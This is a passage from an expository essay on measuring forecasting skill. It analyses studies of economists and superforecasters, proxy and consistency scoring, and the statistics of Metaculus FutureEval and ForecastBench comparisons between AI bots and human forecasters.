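| Growth, best guess, 4 quarters ahead | 0.33 | 0.14–0.42 | 68% | 2% |
| Growth, best guess, 1 quarter ahead | 0.14 | 0.08–0.40 | 19% | 30% |
| Inflation, best guess, 4 quarters ahead | 0.15 | 0.06–0.31 | 33% | 0% |
| Inflation, best guess, 1 quarter ahead | 0.03 | 0.03–0.19 | 3% | 4% |
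| Growth, probabilities, 4 quarters ahead | 0.38 | 0.31–0.60 | 17% | 19% |
| Growth, probabilities, 1 quarter ahead | 0.01 | 0.01–0.24 | 7% | 0% |
| Inflation, probabilities, 4 quarters ahead | 0.33 | 0.23–0.52 | 26% | 4% |
| Inflation, probabilities, 1 quarter ahead | 0.01 | 0.01–0.28 | 5% | 0% |

For best guesses, the top scores are mostly what luck would give the top person in a group this size. Low figures further down the ranking can arise because a few very poor forecasters raise the average error and make everyone else look good. The evidence of skill is stronger for probability forecasts, especially those made one or two quarters ahead. Clements suspected that newcomers might be struggling with the harder task of giving probabilities, but leaving out their first forecasts changed the results little.

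Such a lead can depend heavily on a single year. One member of the panel gave probabilities for inflation in the fourth quarter of every year from 1981 to 2009. In 18 of those 29 years, the forecaster put nearly all the probability on the right range and had a relative score of 0.00. The average score was 0.49, about half the error of the group. But the 2004 score was 6.22, which accounts for more than 40% of the 29-year total. The average would have been much better if the record had ended in 2003, and much worse if it had included a second year like 2004.

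The shuffling also leaves out period luck. Each imaginary forecaster gets a new draw every year, so luck in one year is independent of luck in the next. Real forecasters keep their habits, and a habit that suits a decade will help in most of its years. Clements notes that the test doesn't preserve this kind of dependence between years. A significant result therefore shows that forecasters differ in some lasting way, but the difference could be a habit that happened to suit the years in the sample.

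### Comparing one half of a record with the other

A more direct check is to rank forecasters in one period and see whether the ranking holds in the next. Clements (2022), in *Forecaster Efficiency, Accuracy and Disagreement*, did this with forecasts of output, consumption and investment by the 50 people who answered the US survey most often between 1990 and 2017. The second half of the data includes the financial crisis, when investment fell by about 12% in a single quarter.

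When forecasters were ranked by raw error, their rankings in the two halves were not significantly related. Those who happened to answer in early 2008 made huge errors in their year-ahead forecasts, whatever their skill. After Clements divided each error by the typical error in that survey, the rankings were clearly related for current-quarter forecasts, and related on one of two measures of accuracy for year-ahead forecasts. Because this adjustment gives a crisis quarter no more weight than a quiet one, the result mostly reflects accuracy in ordinary quarters.

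Much of the lasting difference in accuracy between forecasters seems to have come from correctable errors. For each person, Clements fitted a line relating past outcomes to that person's past forecasts, and used it to adjust their next forecast. If someone habitually overreacted to news, for example, the adjustment would pull their forecasts towards the average. Nearly all the corrections used only information available at the time. After these corrections, the relationship between accuracy in the two halves was no longer significant at the 5% level, though for current-quarter forecasts it was still significant at the 10% level.

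In tests of each person against the average forecaster, differences faded quickly as people forecast further ahead. At the 10% significance level, 40% of the panel differed from the average for the current quarter, but only 16% did for a year ahead. If everyone were equally good, about 10% would appear to differ by chance.

### Calm periods and volatile ones

In a revised version of their paper, Rich and Tracy (2024) asked whether the ranking depends on how hard the period was to forecast. They used forecasts of growth, inflation and unemployment, one and two years ahead, from the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters from 1999 to 2018. About 55 institutions answer the survey each quarter. Rich and Tracy kept only forecasters with at least 50 forecasts of a given target, which left between 21 and 34.

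For each forecaster j they fitted a straight line to the record:

error of j in a quarter = α + β × average error of the panel in that quarter + noise.

An average forecaster has α = 0 and β = 1. Suppose a forecaster has α = −0.2 and β = 1.3. When the panel is off by 0.4 percentage points, this forecaster is off by 0.32 and beats the average. When the panel is off by 2 points, they are off by 2.4 and do worse. They match the average when the average error is about 0.67 points.

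Few forecasters had both a low α and a low β, as someone who was simply better would. Most had either a low α and a high β, which made them relatively good in calm quarters, or a high α and a low β, which made them relatively good in volatile ones. For every target except best guesses of inflation a year ahead, Rich and Tracy rejected the hypothesis that everyone has α = 0 and β = 1.

For forecasts of growth a year ahead, Rich and Tracy list how the fitted lines rank 33 forecasters at different levels of difficulty, measured by average error. An average error of 0.5 points corresponds to a fairly quiet quarter, 1.5 points is worse than about 90% of quarters, and 6 points corresponds to the depth of the financial crisis. The table shows how well the ranking at one level predicts the ranking at another, using correlations calculated from their list. A correlation of 1 would mean the same order,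 and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Average error (percentage points) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.25 | −0.17 |
| 0.5 | | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| 1.5 | | | 0.87 |

Accuracy in fairly quiet quarters predicts accuracy in bad ones reasonably well, but accuracy in the calmest quarters doesn't predict accuracy in a crisis. Of the ten best forecasters in the calmest quarters, when the average error is 0.25, three are also among the ten best in a crisis, when it is 6. A random draw would give the same number. The forecaster who ranks first in the calmest quarters ranks 25th in a crisis, and the one who ranks first in a crisis ranks 29th in the calmest quarters.

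These rankings probably exaggerate the reversal. A fitted line pivots around the middle of the data, so luck that pushes it down at one end tends to push it up at the other. Even identical forecasters would seem to split into those who do better in calm periods and those who do better in volatile ones. The formal test allows for this, but the rankings don't. The right-hand column is also based on a handful of quarters in 2008 and 2009, although Rich and Tracy argue that their results don't depend on a few events, because large errors also occurred at other times.

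The differences in overall accuracy are moderate. On growth a year ahead, the best forecaster's squared errors averaged 0.67 times the panel's, and the worst forecaster's averaged 1.55 times. Rich and Tracy also ran a newer simulation test, by Ulrich Hounyo and Kajal Lahiri, which strongly rejects equal ability. That rejection is weak evidence of differences in skill, because the test shows every forecaster doing better than chance, which can't be right when relative scores average about 1. Even the worst forecaster does better, with a score of 1.55 against a simulated range of 2.71 to 4.21. The simulated scores are all about twice as high as the real ones, and relative to the median they are spread about as widely.

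Forecasters who do well or badly on one subject seem to do similarly on others. Scores across targets had correlations of 0.7 to 0.8 for probability forecasts and 0.2 to 0.4 for best guesses. But all the targets cover the same years, so a habit that suited those years, such as giving narrow ranges, would help on all of them.

The pattern also doesn't show that some people understand crises better. Suppose an economist always predicts growth half a point below the consensus. If growth comes in 4 points below the consensus, this economist is off by 3.5 points and the others are off by 4. If growth matches the consensus, this economist is off by 0.5 and the others are exactly right. The fitted line would make this economist look like a specialist in volatile times.

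The average error is also known only after the outcome, so it can't be used as a condition in the Giacomini-White test. Rich and Tracy found that weighting forecasters by their performance beats a simple average of the panel, but only with information from after the event. They doubt that anyone could exploit the pattern in real time, because calm and volatile episodes are hard to predict.

### Superforecasters

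The best-known evidence that forecasting skill lasts comes from tournaments run for IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, from 2011 to 2015. Several research groups asked their own forecasters the same questions about world events. Most questions had deadlines a few weeks to several months away. The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers. After the first year, it grouped the top 2%, whom it called superforecasters, into elite teams.

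*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) reports that superforecasters, who were selected as the top scorers of one year, kept their accuracy for two years in a row, over hundreds of questions. A group selected this way should include some lucky people, so its scores should then fall back towards the average, but the paper reports that they didn't. According to a review by the research group AI Impacts, reposted on the Longterm Wiki, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, and the correlation between forecasters' scores in successive years was about 0.65.

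A correlation of 0.65 is hard to reconcile with 70% of the top 2% keeping their status. If scores follow a bell curve, that correlation would put only about 27% of the group in the top 2% again a year later, and the group's average lead would shrink from 2.4 standard deviations to 1.6. Keeping 70% of them there would require a correlation of about 0.95. Forecasters may have been able to keep the status without finishing in the top 2% again.

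The other likely explanation is that the project changed the conditions after selecting people. Superforecasters worked in teams with other strong forecasters, shared news and questioned each other's reasoning. Mellers and colleagues count this environment among the reasons for their success, along with ability, practice and motivation. Their later scores therefore reflect both the skill they were selected for and the help they got from the new conditions. A cleaner test would have kept half of the top 2% in their original conditions.

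In Aldous's simulated tournament, the winner typically ranked around 100th of 300 in accuracy, which is a reason to doubt any selection based on winning. A second year of results removes much of that doubt, because independent luck doesn't carry over. The project also picked a group, and a few lucky members do little harm to a team's average. *Superforecasting*, Tetlock's book on the project, relies on the same argument, and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) accepts it as the answer to the suggestion that superforecasters were random guessers who got lucky.

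But both seasons fell within four years and had similar kinds of question. If most questions in both resolved in favour of the status quo, forecasters who habitually expected little change would have scored well each time, even without skill.

Past accuracy also takes time to become a useful predictor. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein and colleagues, 2021) followed two seasons of a geopolitical tournament and compared how well earlier scores and personal traits predicted later accuracy. Traits such as intelligence helped early on, when few questions had resolved. Past accuracy became the stronger predictor as results accumulated.

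### One spectacular call

Forecasters' public reputations often rest on much less evidence than a season of scores, such as one correct prediction of a crash. Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and economists' forecasts published in the Wall Street Journal.

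For example, suppose outcomes have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and every forecaster sees a clue equal to the outcome plus independent noise with the same average and standard deviation. The best forecast is half the clue, because half of the clue's variance comes from noise. A careful forecaster reports half the clue and has an average squared error of 0.5, while an impulsive one reports the clue itself and has an average squared error of 1.

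Now suppose the outcome is 2, which is extreme. The careful forecaster's predictions centre on 1 and have a 16% chance of landing within half a point of the outcome. The impulsive forecaster's predictions centre on 2 and have a 38% chance. If the two types are equally common, someone who called this event correctly has a 71% chance of being impulsive. NYU Stern, where Fang teaches, summarises the reasoning similarly: people who use all the available information rarely make extreme predictions, because extreme outcomes are rare.

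The newspaper data show the same pattern. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* describes three years of quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation. The experts known for a big win against the consensus were the worst forecasters over the whole period.

Denrell and Fang's data run only from mid-2002 to mid-2005, a short record for a claim about extremes. The blog Daily Speculations objects to this and asks why they didn't use more years or newer ones. The choice of period matters because the number of extreme outcomes in it affects the overall score. In the example, the careful forecaster's expected squared error is 0.25 plus a quarter of the squared outcome, while the impulsive forecaster's is always 1, so the impulsive forecaster does better in any period where outcomes typically lie more than 1.73 standard deviations from the average.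 Forecasters who made extreme calls could have scored better in a sample that included the 2008 crisis, though under the model careful forecasters would still score better over a long enough record.

### Scoring forecasters by agreement

All this evidence requires waiting for outcomes. *Proxy scoring* avoids the wait by comparing each forecast with a crowd's combined forecast. If the crowd says 30% and a forecaster says 35%, the penalty is 0.05², or 0.0025.

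Write q for the forecast, c for the crowd's probability and p for the best attainable one. Then

(q − c)² = (q − p)² + (c − p)² − 2(q − p)(c − p).

The first term is the forecaster's own error, which is what an organiser wants to measure. The second is the crowd's error, which is the same for every forecaster on a given question. If the forecaster's errors are unrelated to the crowd's, the third term averages out, and ranking forecasters by closeness to the crowd also ranks them by skill.

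Scoring forecasts against the crowd's forecast instead of the outcome removes most of the noise. Suppose one forecaster is always right about the probability, another is always 10 points off, and the crowd is typically 5 points off in unrelated ways. About seven questions would then give 80% power to tell the two forecasters apart, compared with about 620 when scoring against the outcomes of events that each had a 50% chance.

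The newsletter Telling the Future reports that scoring forecasters on their agreement with others has proved almost as effective as scoring them on actual results. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2023), in *The Wisdom of Many in Few*, tested one such method in an experiment where everyone forecast the same events at the same times. Small groups chosen for their agreement with others, and even single forecasters chosen this way, went on to be about as accurate as much larger crowds. Studies of economists' forecasts by Clements and by Rich and Tracy also found that those further from the consensus tended to be less accurate.

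The third term of the formula makes forecasters look better than they are when they share the crowd's mistake. Suppose an event has a 20% chance, but the crowd says 5% because nothing like it has happened before. Someone who also says 5% gets a perfect proxy score, while someone who says 20% is penalized. Proxy scores could therefore be most misleading when a good dissenter would be most valuable. Language models trained on much the same text may share many of their errors, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between people who reason independently.

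Forecasters can also game a proxy score by reporting what they expect the crowd to say. In *Metapredictions as Tools for Identifying Talented Forecasters* (2024), Himmelstein and colleagues separately asked participants to predict what an average forecaster and a superforecaster would say. They found that these predictions can help to identify good forecasters.

### A one-hour test

The Forecasting Research Institute has developed a test meant to find good forecasters without a tournament. *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, by Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, describes one type of item, in which a person gives five increasing numbers that together describe how likely different values of a future quantity are. Statistical models developed for school examinations can separate the person's ability from the difficulty of the item.

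*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* (Himmelstein and colleagues, 2024) reports that a one-hour version of the test explains 75% of the variation in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events. *Telling the Future* puts the figure at more than 60%. These figures are equivalent to correlations of about 0.87 and 0.77, both higher than the 0.65 between successive years of the geopolitical tournament. The studies measured accuracy on different questions and in different ways, so the higher correlations don't show that an hour of testing predicts accuracy better than a year of forecasts does.

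A high correlation also applies only to the kind of period in which the researchers measured accuracy. If the forecast events fell in a few ordinary months, the test identifies people who forecast well in ordinary months. Someone who extends trends sensibly and gives well-judged ranges would score highly, but their ranges might be far too narrow when a trend breaks. To check this, researchers would need to give the test to many people before a shock and score their forecasts throughout it.

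### Logical consistency

Another approach is to look for contradictions between a forecaster's answers. The chance that a government falls by June can't be higher than the chance that it falls by December, and the chances of an event happening and not happening must add up to 100%. Language models suit such checks because they can answer thousands of related questions without remembering earlier answers. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr found in 2023 that GPT-4, then a leading model, often broke such rules.

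Contradictory forecasts add a penalty that doesn't depend on the outcome. Suppose a model puts an event at 60% and, asked separately, also puts its opposite at 60%. Its two Brier penalties total 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52 whether or not the event happens, while answering 50% to both would total 0.50. In general, for answers a and b, the avoidable penalty over the pair is (a + b − 1)²/2. Consistency checks can therefore measure this part of a forecaster's error without outcome luck or period luck.

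*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measured a model's inconsistency by how much a trader could earn by betting against its contradictory answers. More consistent models tended to have better Brier scores once the questions resolved. For people, *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2021) lists coherence among the traits that predict accuracy, but rates past accuracy as a better predictor than any of them.

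A correlation across models may be little help in comparing two models of similar ability. More capable models tend to be better at both logic and forecasting, so the correlation could hold between weak and strong models and disappear among the strongest. Developers could also train a model to give consistent answers without improving its knowledge of the world, since a model that answers 50% to every question and to its opposite is perfectly consistent on each pair.

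An unprecedented period widens this gap, because the errors that matter then are likely to come from a shared false assumption. In the earlier game with a hidden coin, the gambler who always says two thirds for heads and one third for tails gives consistent answers but is wrong about the hidden coin half the time, and no one could tell which half from the answers alone.

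## Tournaments where humans and AI answer the same questions

The most direct way to compare people with AI systems is to give both the same questions before anyone knows the answers. The forecasting site Metaculus has done this since 2024 in a series of tournaments called FutureEval. Each season has only about 100 shared questions, so luck can easily affect the result.

### How FutureEval works

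Developers enter forecasting programs, or bots, most of which combine language models with news searches. In spring 2026 there were 173 bots and 297 scored questions, on subjects from Tesla's deliveries to the price of petrol. Ten professional forecasters, the Pros, answered 99 of these questions. Metaculus chooses Pros for their past accuracy and clear explanations. The Pros had three days for each question and could discuss it among themselves. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts.

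Metaculus then combines each side's forecasts into a team forecast, which is the median for yes/no questions. It chooses the bot team by ranking all the bots on the questions the Pros did not answer and taking the top ten, so that bots don't make the team through luck on the questions used for the comparison. This doesn't remove period luck, because a bot whose habits suited early 2026 had an advantage on both sets of questions, whereas the Pros had qualified in earlier years.

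The *head-to-head score* on a question is 100 × ln(b/a), where b is the probability the bots gave to what happened and a is the probability the Pros gave to it. This is the bots' log score minus the Pros', so a positive number means the bots did better. If the bots give an event an 80% chance and the Pros give it 60%, the score is 29 if the event happens and −69 if it doesn't.

| Season | Shared questions | Bot team's average score | 95% interval | Implied spread per question |
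|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 113 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | 57 |
| Q4 2024 | 96 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | 49 |
| Q1 2025 | 96 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | 53 |
| Q2 2025 | 93 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | 42 |
| Spring 2026 | 99 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | 18 |
| Summer 2026 | 100 (assumed) | −0.26 | −6.6 to 6.1 | 32 |

The last column is the standard deviation of the score on a single question, calculated from the width of the interval. The summer interval and standard deviation are estimates based on the significance test in Wilson (2026), *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*.

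For a sense of scale, suppose every event has a 50% chance and the Pros always say 50%. Bots that are always 29 percentage points off would then score −20 on average, and bots that are always 8 percentage points off would score −1.25.

### Which changes exceed the noise

The bots' score rose by 18.8 points between Q2 2025 and spring 2026, the only change between consecutive seasons that is clearly larger than luck in the questions would produce. The standard errors of the two averages are 4.3 and 1.8, so the standard error of the change is √(4.3² + 1.8²) = 4.7, and the rise is four times that. No other change is more than 1.2 times its standard error.

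The apparent decline during the first year could easily have been noise. The four scores average about −15 when weighted by precision, and luck alone would spread them at least this widely about 30% of the time. Metaculus likewise concluded that the bots' true score might have been −15 throughout.

These calculations leave out period luck. The 2026 improvement would fall short of significance if period luck shifted scores from season to season with a standard deviation of about 6 points or more. The first four scores had a standard deviation of 5.2, and luck in the questions alone would produce about 5.0. This suggests that the shifts from period luck were small, although four seasons are too few to rule out a standard deviation of 6 points.

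The question types also changed between seasons. All the questions were yes/no in 2024. Metaculus added numerical and multiple-choice questions in 2025, and the bots did worse on these new types. Multiple-choice questions then became less common in the Pro comparison, falling from 17 in Q2 2025 to 9 in spring 2026. But reweighting the bots' Q2 scores on each type to match the spring mix only raises their overall score from −20.0 to −18.7, so the change in mix explains little of the improvement.

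A bot that stays nearly the same can serve as a control. Metaculus ran one on GPT-4o with almost the same prompt each season, and it finished 4th of 55, 17th of 44, 44th of 45 and 82nd of 96. Competing bots therefore probably improved over the year, even though the gap to the Pros did not shrink. Metaculus suggests that the Pros also improved as they got used to working as a team. The evidence is imperfect because the control's news source changed after the first season, and a similar bot running Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell less steadily.

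### How many questions a small lead needs

The Pros led by 1.25 points in spring 2026. By the sample-size formula derived earlier, confirming a true gap of that size with 80% power takes

6.18 × 18.15² / 1.25² ≈ 1,300 questions,

or about 13 seasons. With the larger spread estimated for the summer, it takes about 4,000. With 99 questions and the spring spread, Metaculus could expect to detect only a gap of 4.5 points or more.

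The spring result is consistent with either the Pros or the bots forecasting perfectly. If every event has a 50% chance, and the Pros correctly say 50% while the bots say 59%, the bots gain 17 points when an event happens and lose 20 when it doesn't. They lose 1.7 points on average, with the same 18-point spread as in the spring. If instead the bots correctly say 50% and the Pros say 59%, the bots gain 1.7 points on average. The interval from −4.87 to 2.37 contains both averages.

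### Did the two teams' forecasts converge?

The spread per question fell from 42 points in Q2 2025 to 18 in spring 2026, which is why the spring interval is so narrow. One possible reason for the fall is that the two teams had come to give similar forecasts. In the example with 50% events, a spread of 42 corresponds to forecasts of 50% and 70%, and a spread of 18 to 50% and 59%, so a typical disagreement would have shrunk from 20 percentage points to 9.

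This is an inference from the scores, and comparing the two teams' forecasts directly would test it better. The resolutions give little support to a rival explanation, that the spring questions were less uncertain, which would also reduce the spread. In the bot tournament, 20% of yes/no questions resolved yes in Q2 2025, compared with 33% in spring 2026, and a share closer to half usually means more uncertainty.

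Convergence would also have reduced the Pros' average lead. When one team gives the best attainable probabilities, its expected lead is roughly half the squared spread. This predicts a lead of 0.42²/2 ≈ 0.09, or about 9 points, for Q2 2025 and 1.6 points for spring 2026. The actual spring lead of 1.25 points is close to the prediction, but the Q2 lead of 20 points is more than twice as large as predicted. Either the Pros were lucky in Q2, or their forecasts were in the right direction but not extreme enough. If they were lucky, the true improvement between the two seasons was smaller than 18.8 points.

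The estimated summer spread of 32 does not fit well with steady convergence. Perhaps the teams disagreed more again, or the spring had few large surprises. A spread calculated from about 100 questions depends heavily on the most extreme ones. In Q4 2024, for example, the bot lost 197 points on a single question about temperatures in Miami and Anchorage. One such loss in spring 2026 would have raised the spread from 18 to about 27 and more than doubled the Pros' lead.

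### Winning more often but not by much

The Pros scored better on 64% of the spring questions. If each side were equally likely to win any given question, the Pros would win that many only about once in 200 seasons. The Pros were clearly ahead in wins, but the average scores were close to even because, according to Metaculus, many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. If the Pros' average win was worth 10 points, for example, the bots' average win must have been worth about 14.

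A high win rate can come from bolder forecasts instead of more accurate ones. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, the Pros say 95% and the bots say 85%, so both are 5 points off. The event happens nine times in ten, and the Pros then win by 11 points. When it doesn't happen, the bots win by 110. The Pros win 90% of these questions, but the bots come out ahead by an average of 1 point per question.

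The Pros made bolder forecasts than the bot in the early seasons. In Q4 2024, the lowest fifth of their forecasts averaged 2% and the highest fifth 87%, compared with 7% and 76% for the bot, according to Metaculus. If the Pros remained bolder in 2026, that could explain the pattern. The average score is a better measure of skill than the number of wins because only the average score rewards honest probabilities.

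### Seasons that hung on one or two answers

In Q4 2024 the bot team consisted of a single bot, pgodzinai, because adding others would have lowered the team's score on the qualifying questions. It lost to the Pros by 8.9 points, a difference that was not statistically significant. One question was whether Nvidia would end the year as the world's most valuable company. The Pros gave this a 72% chance and the bot gave it 3%, partly because the bot used a market value of $1.2 trillion instead of the actual $3.6 trillion. Nvidia did not finish first, so the error helped the bot gain 124 points on the question.

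If Nvidia had finished first, the bot would have lost 318 points instead, and its season average would have been about −13.5 with full weight on that question. Luck alone would produce a gap that large in either direction about 2% of the time, so Nvidia's position on one day kept the Pros' lead from being statistically significant.

Any forecaster's five worst results out of 96 will look almost impossible, so the bot's five worst questions don't show that it was badly wrong. All five resolved yes, which had a chance of about 1 in 4,300 by the bot's own probabilities. Similarly, on the five questions where the bot gained most, the actual outcomes had a chance of about 1 in 2,100 by the Pros' probabilities.

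The Q3 2024 result was nearly as fragile in the other direction. The Pros' lead was significant, but the interval ended only 0.7 points below zero. The bots' five best scores all came on questions where the Pros were confident and wrong, which Metaculus attributes mostly to luck. One more such miss could have made the lead insignificant. If the Pros forecast 90% and the bots forecast 60%, the bots' score on that question is 180 points higher if the answer is no than if it is yes, a difference of 1.6 points when averaged over 113 questions.

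In 2026 the order of the teams was even easier to reverse. The Pros led by 124 points over the whole spring season, as many as pgodzinai had gained on the Nvidia question alone.

### Individual ranks and the Metaculus Cup

Metaculus also ranks individual Pros and bots together. All ten Pros finished above every bot in Q1 and Q2 2025. Nine did in spring 2026, but only four did in the summer. The drop from nine to four may exaggerate the change, because the spring scores were already close. The ninth Pro averaged 20.6 points per question that spring and the best bot 20.5, each with an interval of at least 6 points on either side. The Pros could also read each other's forecasts, so they shared some of their luck and their ranks are not ten independent results.

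The near-even team scores are for the combined forecast of ten selected bots. Some other results were weaker. The best spring bot scored −4.5 on its own against the Pro team, and Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 in the summer.

In the Metaculus Cup, a separate tournament open to the public, bots compete directly with hundreds of people. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with the AI company Preseen, notes that it came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On 20 August, with the summer Cup still running, bots held five of the top ten places, including first. De Neufville compares such results to exhibition matches.

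A bot named laertes led in the summer with 661 points. A person came second with 621, and the fifth-placed forecaster had 533. Suppose the gap between two leading forecasters varies by 18 points per question, as it did between the teams in the spring. Over fifty questions, luck would then change the gap between their totals by about 128 points, the distance between first and fifth place. The true spread could be larger, because individuals vary more than teams, or smaller, because the Cup averages scores over the life of each question. Either way, a lead of 40 points is very weak evidence of who is better.

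A bot that ranks high in the Cup has outscored most entrants but may not be more skilled than they are, because the Cup ranks people by total points and many answer only a few questions. In Q1 2025 a simple bot running OpenAI's o1 came 25th of 617, and Metaculus warned that this did not necessarily make it better than 95% of participants. In spring 2026 a similar bot running Claude ranked 33rd against all 1,130 people, and also 33rd against only the 54 who had answered more than three quarters of the questions.

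Repeated high finishes are better evidence of skill than a single one. The bots pgodzinai and manticAI both finished in the top ten of the bot tournament in Q4 2024, Q1 2025, Q2 2025 and spring 2026. Luck on individual questions is very unlikely to give two bots such a record. Their results show lasting skill relative to other bots, or at least lasting skill among their developers, who could replace the underlying models at any time.

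### Why "not significantly different" does not mean "equal"

In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) inferred a statistical tie from the spring Cup, where Preseen finished third behind two people on about fifty questions. But a contest that short would usually fail to separate the leaders even if one of them were considerably better. When a difference is not significant, the true gap could be zero or any other value in the confidence interval.

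The same confusion arose when Metaculus published its Q4 2024 results under a title about bots closing the gap. One reader at first took the lack of a statistically significant difference to mean that bots were almost as good as Pros, then realized that a contest with a single question would also have shown no significant difference. A Metaculus employee agreed that the title was a bit dramatic.

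Showing that two teams are about equal requires an *equivalence test*. The organiser sets a margin in advance, which is the largest gap that would not matter, then checks whether the data rule out a larger gap. At the usual 5% level, the data do so if the whole 90% interval for the gap lies within the margin. For spring 2026 that interval runs from −4.3 to 1.8, so the teams would count as equivalent with a margin of 5 points but not 4.

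A margin of 5 points is generous because, on events with a 50% chance, it is the expected gap between a perfect forecaster and one who is always 15 percentage points off. A margin of 2 points corresponds to an error of 10 percentage points. If the two teams were equally skilled and the spread stayed at 18, an organiser would need about 700 questions for an 80% chance of showing that they were within 2 points of each other.

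Earlier claims of parity rest on much less data. In 2024 Schoenegger and colleagues found that the combined forecasts of 12 language models rivalled those of a human crowd on 31 questions from a 2023 tournament. *ForecastBench: A Dynamic Benchmark of AI Forecasting Capabilities* (2024) calls that result statistically imprecise. If the two crowds' forecasts were typically 15 percentage points apart on events with a 50% chance, a test on 31 questions would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap in Brier score only if the gap were at least about 0.067. A forecaster would have to be 26 percentage points off on every question to fall that far behind a perfect one.

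The AIA Forecaster paper compares the system with market prices on 64 live questions in August 2025, and reports that 64 were too few to show which was more accurate. If the system's forecasts were typically 10 percentage points from the market's, the smallest difference in score the test could reliably detect was about 0.03. The questions also all came from a period of less than two weeks.

The word "parity" needs the same care in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which bases its comparison on overlapping intervals from a larger benchmark. A bot team and a Pro team could have overlapping intervals every season even if one was always slightly better, and pooling the seasons would reveal that gap sooner. For the two 2026 seasons, the precision-weighted average is −1.0, with an interval from about −4.1 to 2.1. That rules out a Pro lead as large as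 the 15 points of the first four seasons, but is consistent with a modest lead by either side.

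## Leaderboards that compare forecasters scored in different periods

FutureEval can give people and bots the same questions because each season is a new contest, but a permanent leaderboard has to rank entrants who took part at different times. New AI models appear every few weeks, and a fair test of each can use only events after its training cutoff. Similarly, people can't be tested now on events from 2024, because they have already lived through them.

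Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *ForecastBench*, argue that any fixed set of questions becomes obsolete once new models have cutoffs later than the dates the questions resolved. The alternative is to ask about future events and wait for the outcomes, which can take months or years, as Paleka and colleagues note. Organisers therefore keep adding questions and score each model on those asked while it took part. To rank all the models in one list, they have to estimate how hard each model's questions were.

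### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, is the best-known leaderboard of this kind and also ranks a group of superforecasters. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, describe its design as of October 2025. Every two weeks the institute releases 500 yes/no questions, half of each kind:

- *Dataset questions* come from templates that software fills in from public data series. One asked whether a measure of expected inflation would be higher a year later.
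- *Market questions* come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and a forecasting site run by RAND. One asked whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030.

The institute averages an entrant's scores on each kind separately, then averages the two results, so each kind counts for half of the overall score.

There are two main leaderboards. The baseline board tests models without search tools or market prices. On the tournament board, developers can use any tools, and entrants see each market question's price from about ten days before the forecasts are due. Claims that AI has caught up with superforecasters refer to the tournament board.

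### Estimating how hard a question was

For dataset questions, the institute uses a *two-way fixed-effects model*, which treats each score as a sum:

score of forecaster i on question j = αᵢ + γⱼ + noise.

Here αᵢ is the forecaster's lasting error and γⱼ is the question's difficulty. The institute estimates all the α's and γ's together from every score on the leaderboard. If strong forecasters did badly on a question, its γ is high, and the adjustment subtracts more from everyone's score on it.

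Two forecasters who never answered the same question can still be compared through other forecasters who answered some of the same questions as each of them. Suppose superforecasters beat an older model by 0.030 on questions from 2024, and a new model beats the same older model by 0.035 on questions from 2026. The new model's estimated lead over the superforecasters is then 0.005. If each measured gap has a standard error of 0.010, this estimate has a standard error of 0.014.

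This reasoning requires the older model to be equally good in both years. If outdated knowledge had increased its error by 0.010, the superforecasters would actually be 0.005 ahead. The fixed-effects model would wrongly attribute this increase to harder questions, making new entrants look better than they are. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* cites two studies in which language models' forecasts became less accurate over time, even when the models could look up recent information.

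The institute limits this problem by excluding models from the difficulty estimates once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. But then no single model can link the superforecasters, who made their forecasts in July 2024, to a system that entered in 2026. The comparison relies on at least two generations of models, and each generation's knowledge becomes slightly outdated during its year. Dataset questions state the current value of the series, which probably reduces the resulting error.

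### The market price as a yardstick

On the tournament board, the institute measures the difficulty of a market question by the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The adjusted score is therefore the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's, averaged over questions. This is the paired comparison described earlier, with the market as the second forecaster, so it cancels much of the outcome luck.

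Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reconstructed these scores from the benchmark's public code and data. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on market questions and the market had 0.1003, which makes their adjusted score −0.0173. To get back to a familiar scale, the institute adds the market's average Brier score over the whole pool of questions. It then converts the result into a *Brier Index*, which Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds, in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, define as

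Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100.

A perfect forecaster has an index of 100, and someone who always says 50% has an index of 50. Kučinskas and colleagues first described the index as strictly proper. A reader pointed out that on a single question it measures the plain distance between the forecast and the outcome, which rewards exaggerated forecasts, and the Forecasting Research Institute accepted the correction. This doesn't affect the ranking, because a lower average Brier score always gives a higher index.

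The index can change when nothing about the forecaster has changed. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell by 4.7 points in four months because newly resolved questions made the pool harder.

| | 9 April 2026 | 10 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' adjusted score | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
| Market's average Brier score | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
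| Index of the market price on the due date | 76.3 | 72.3 |

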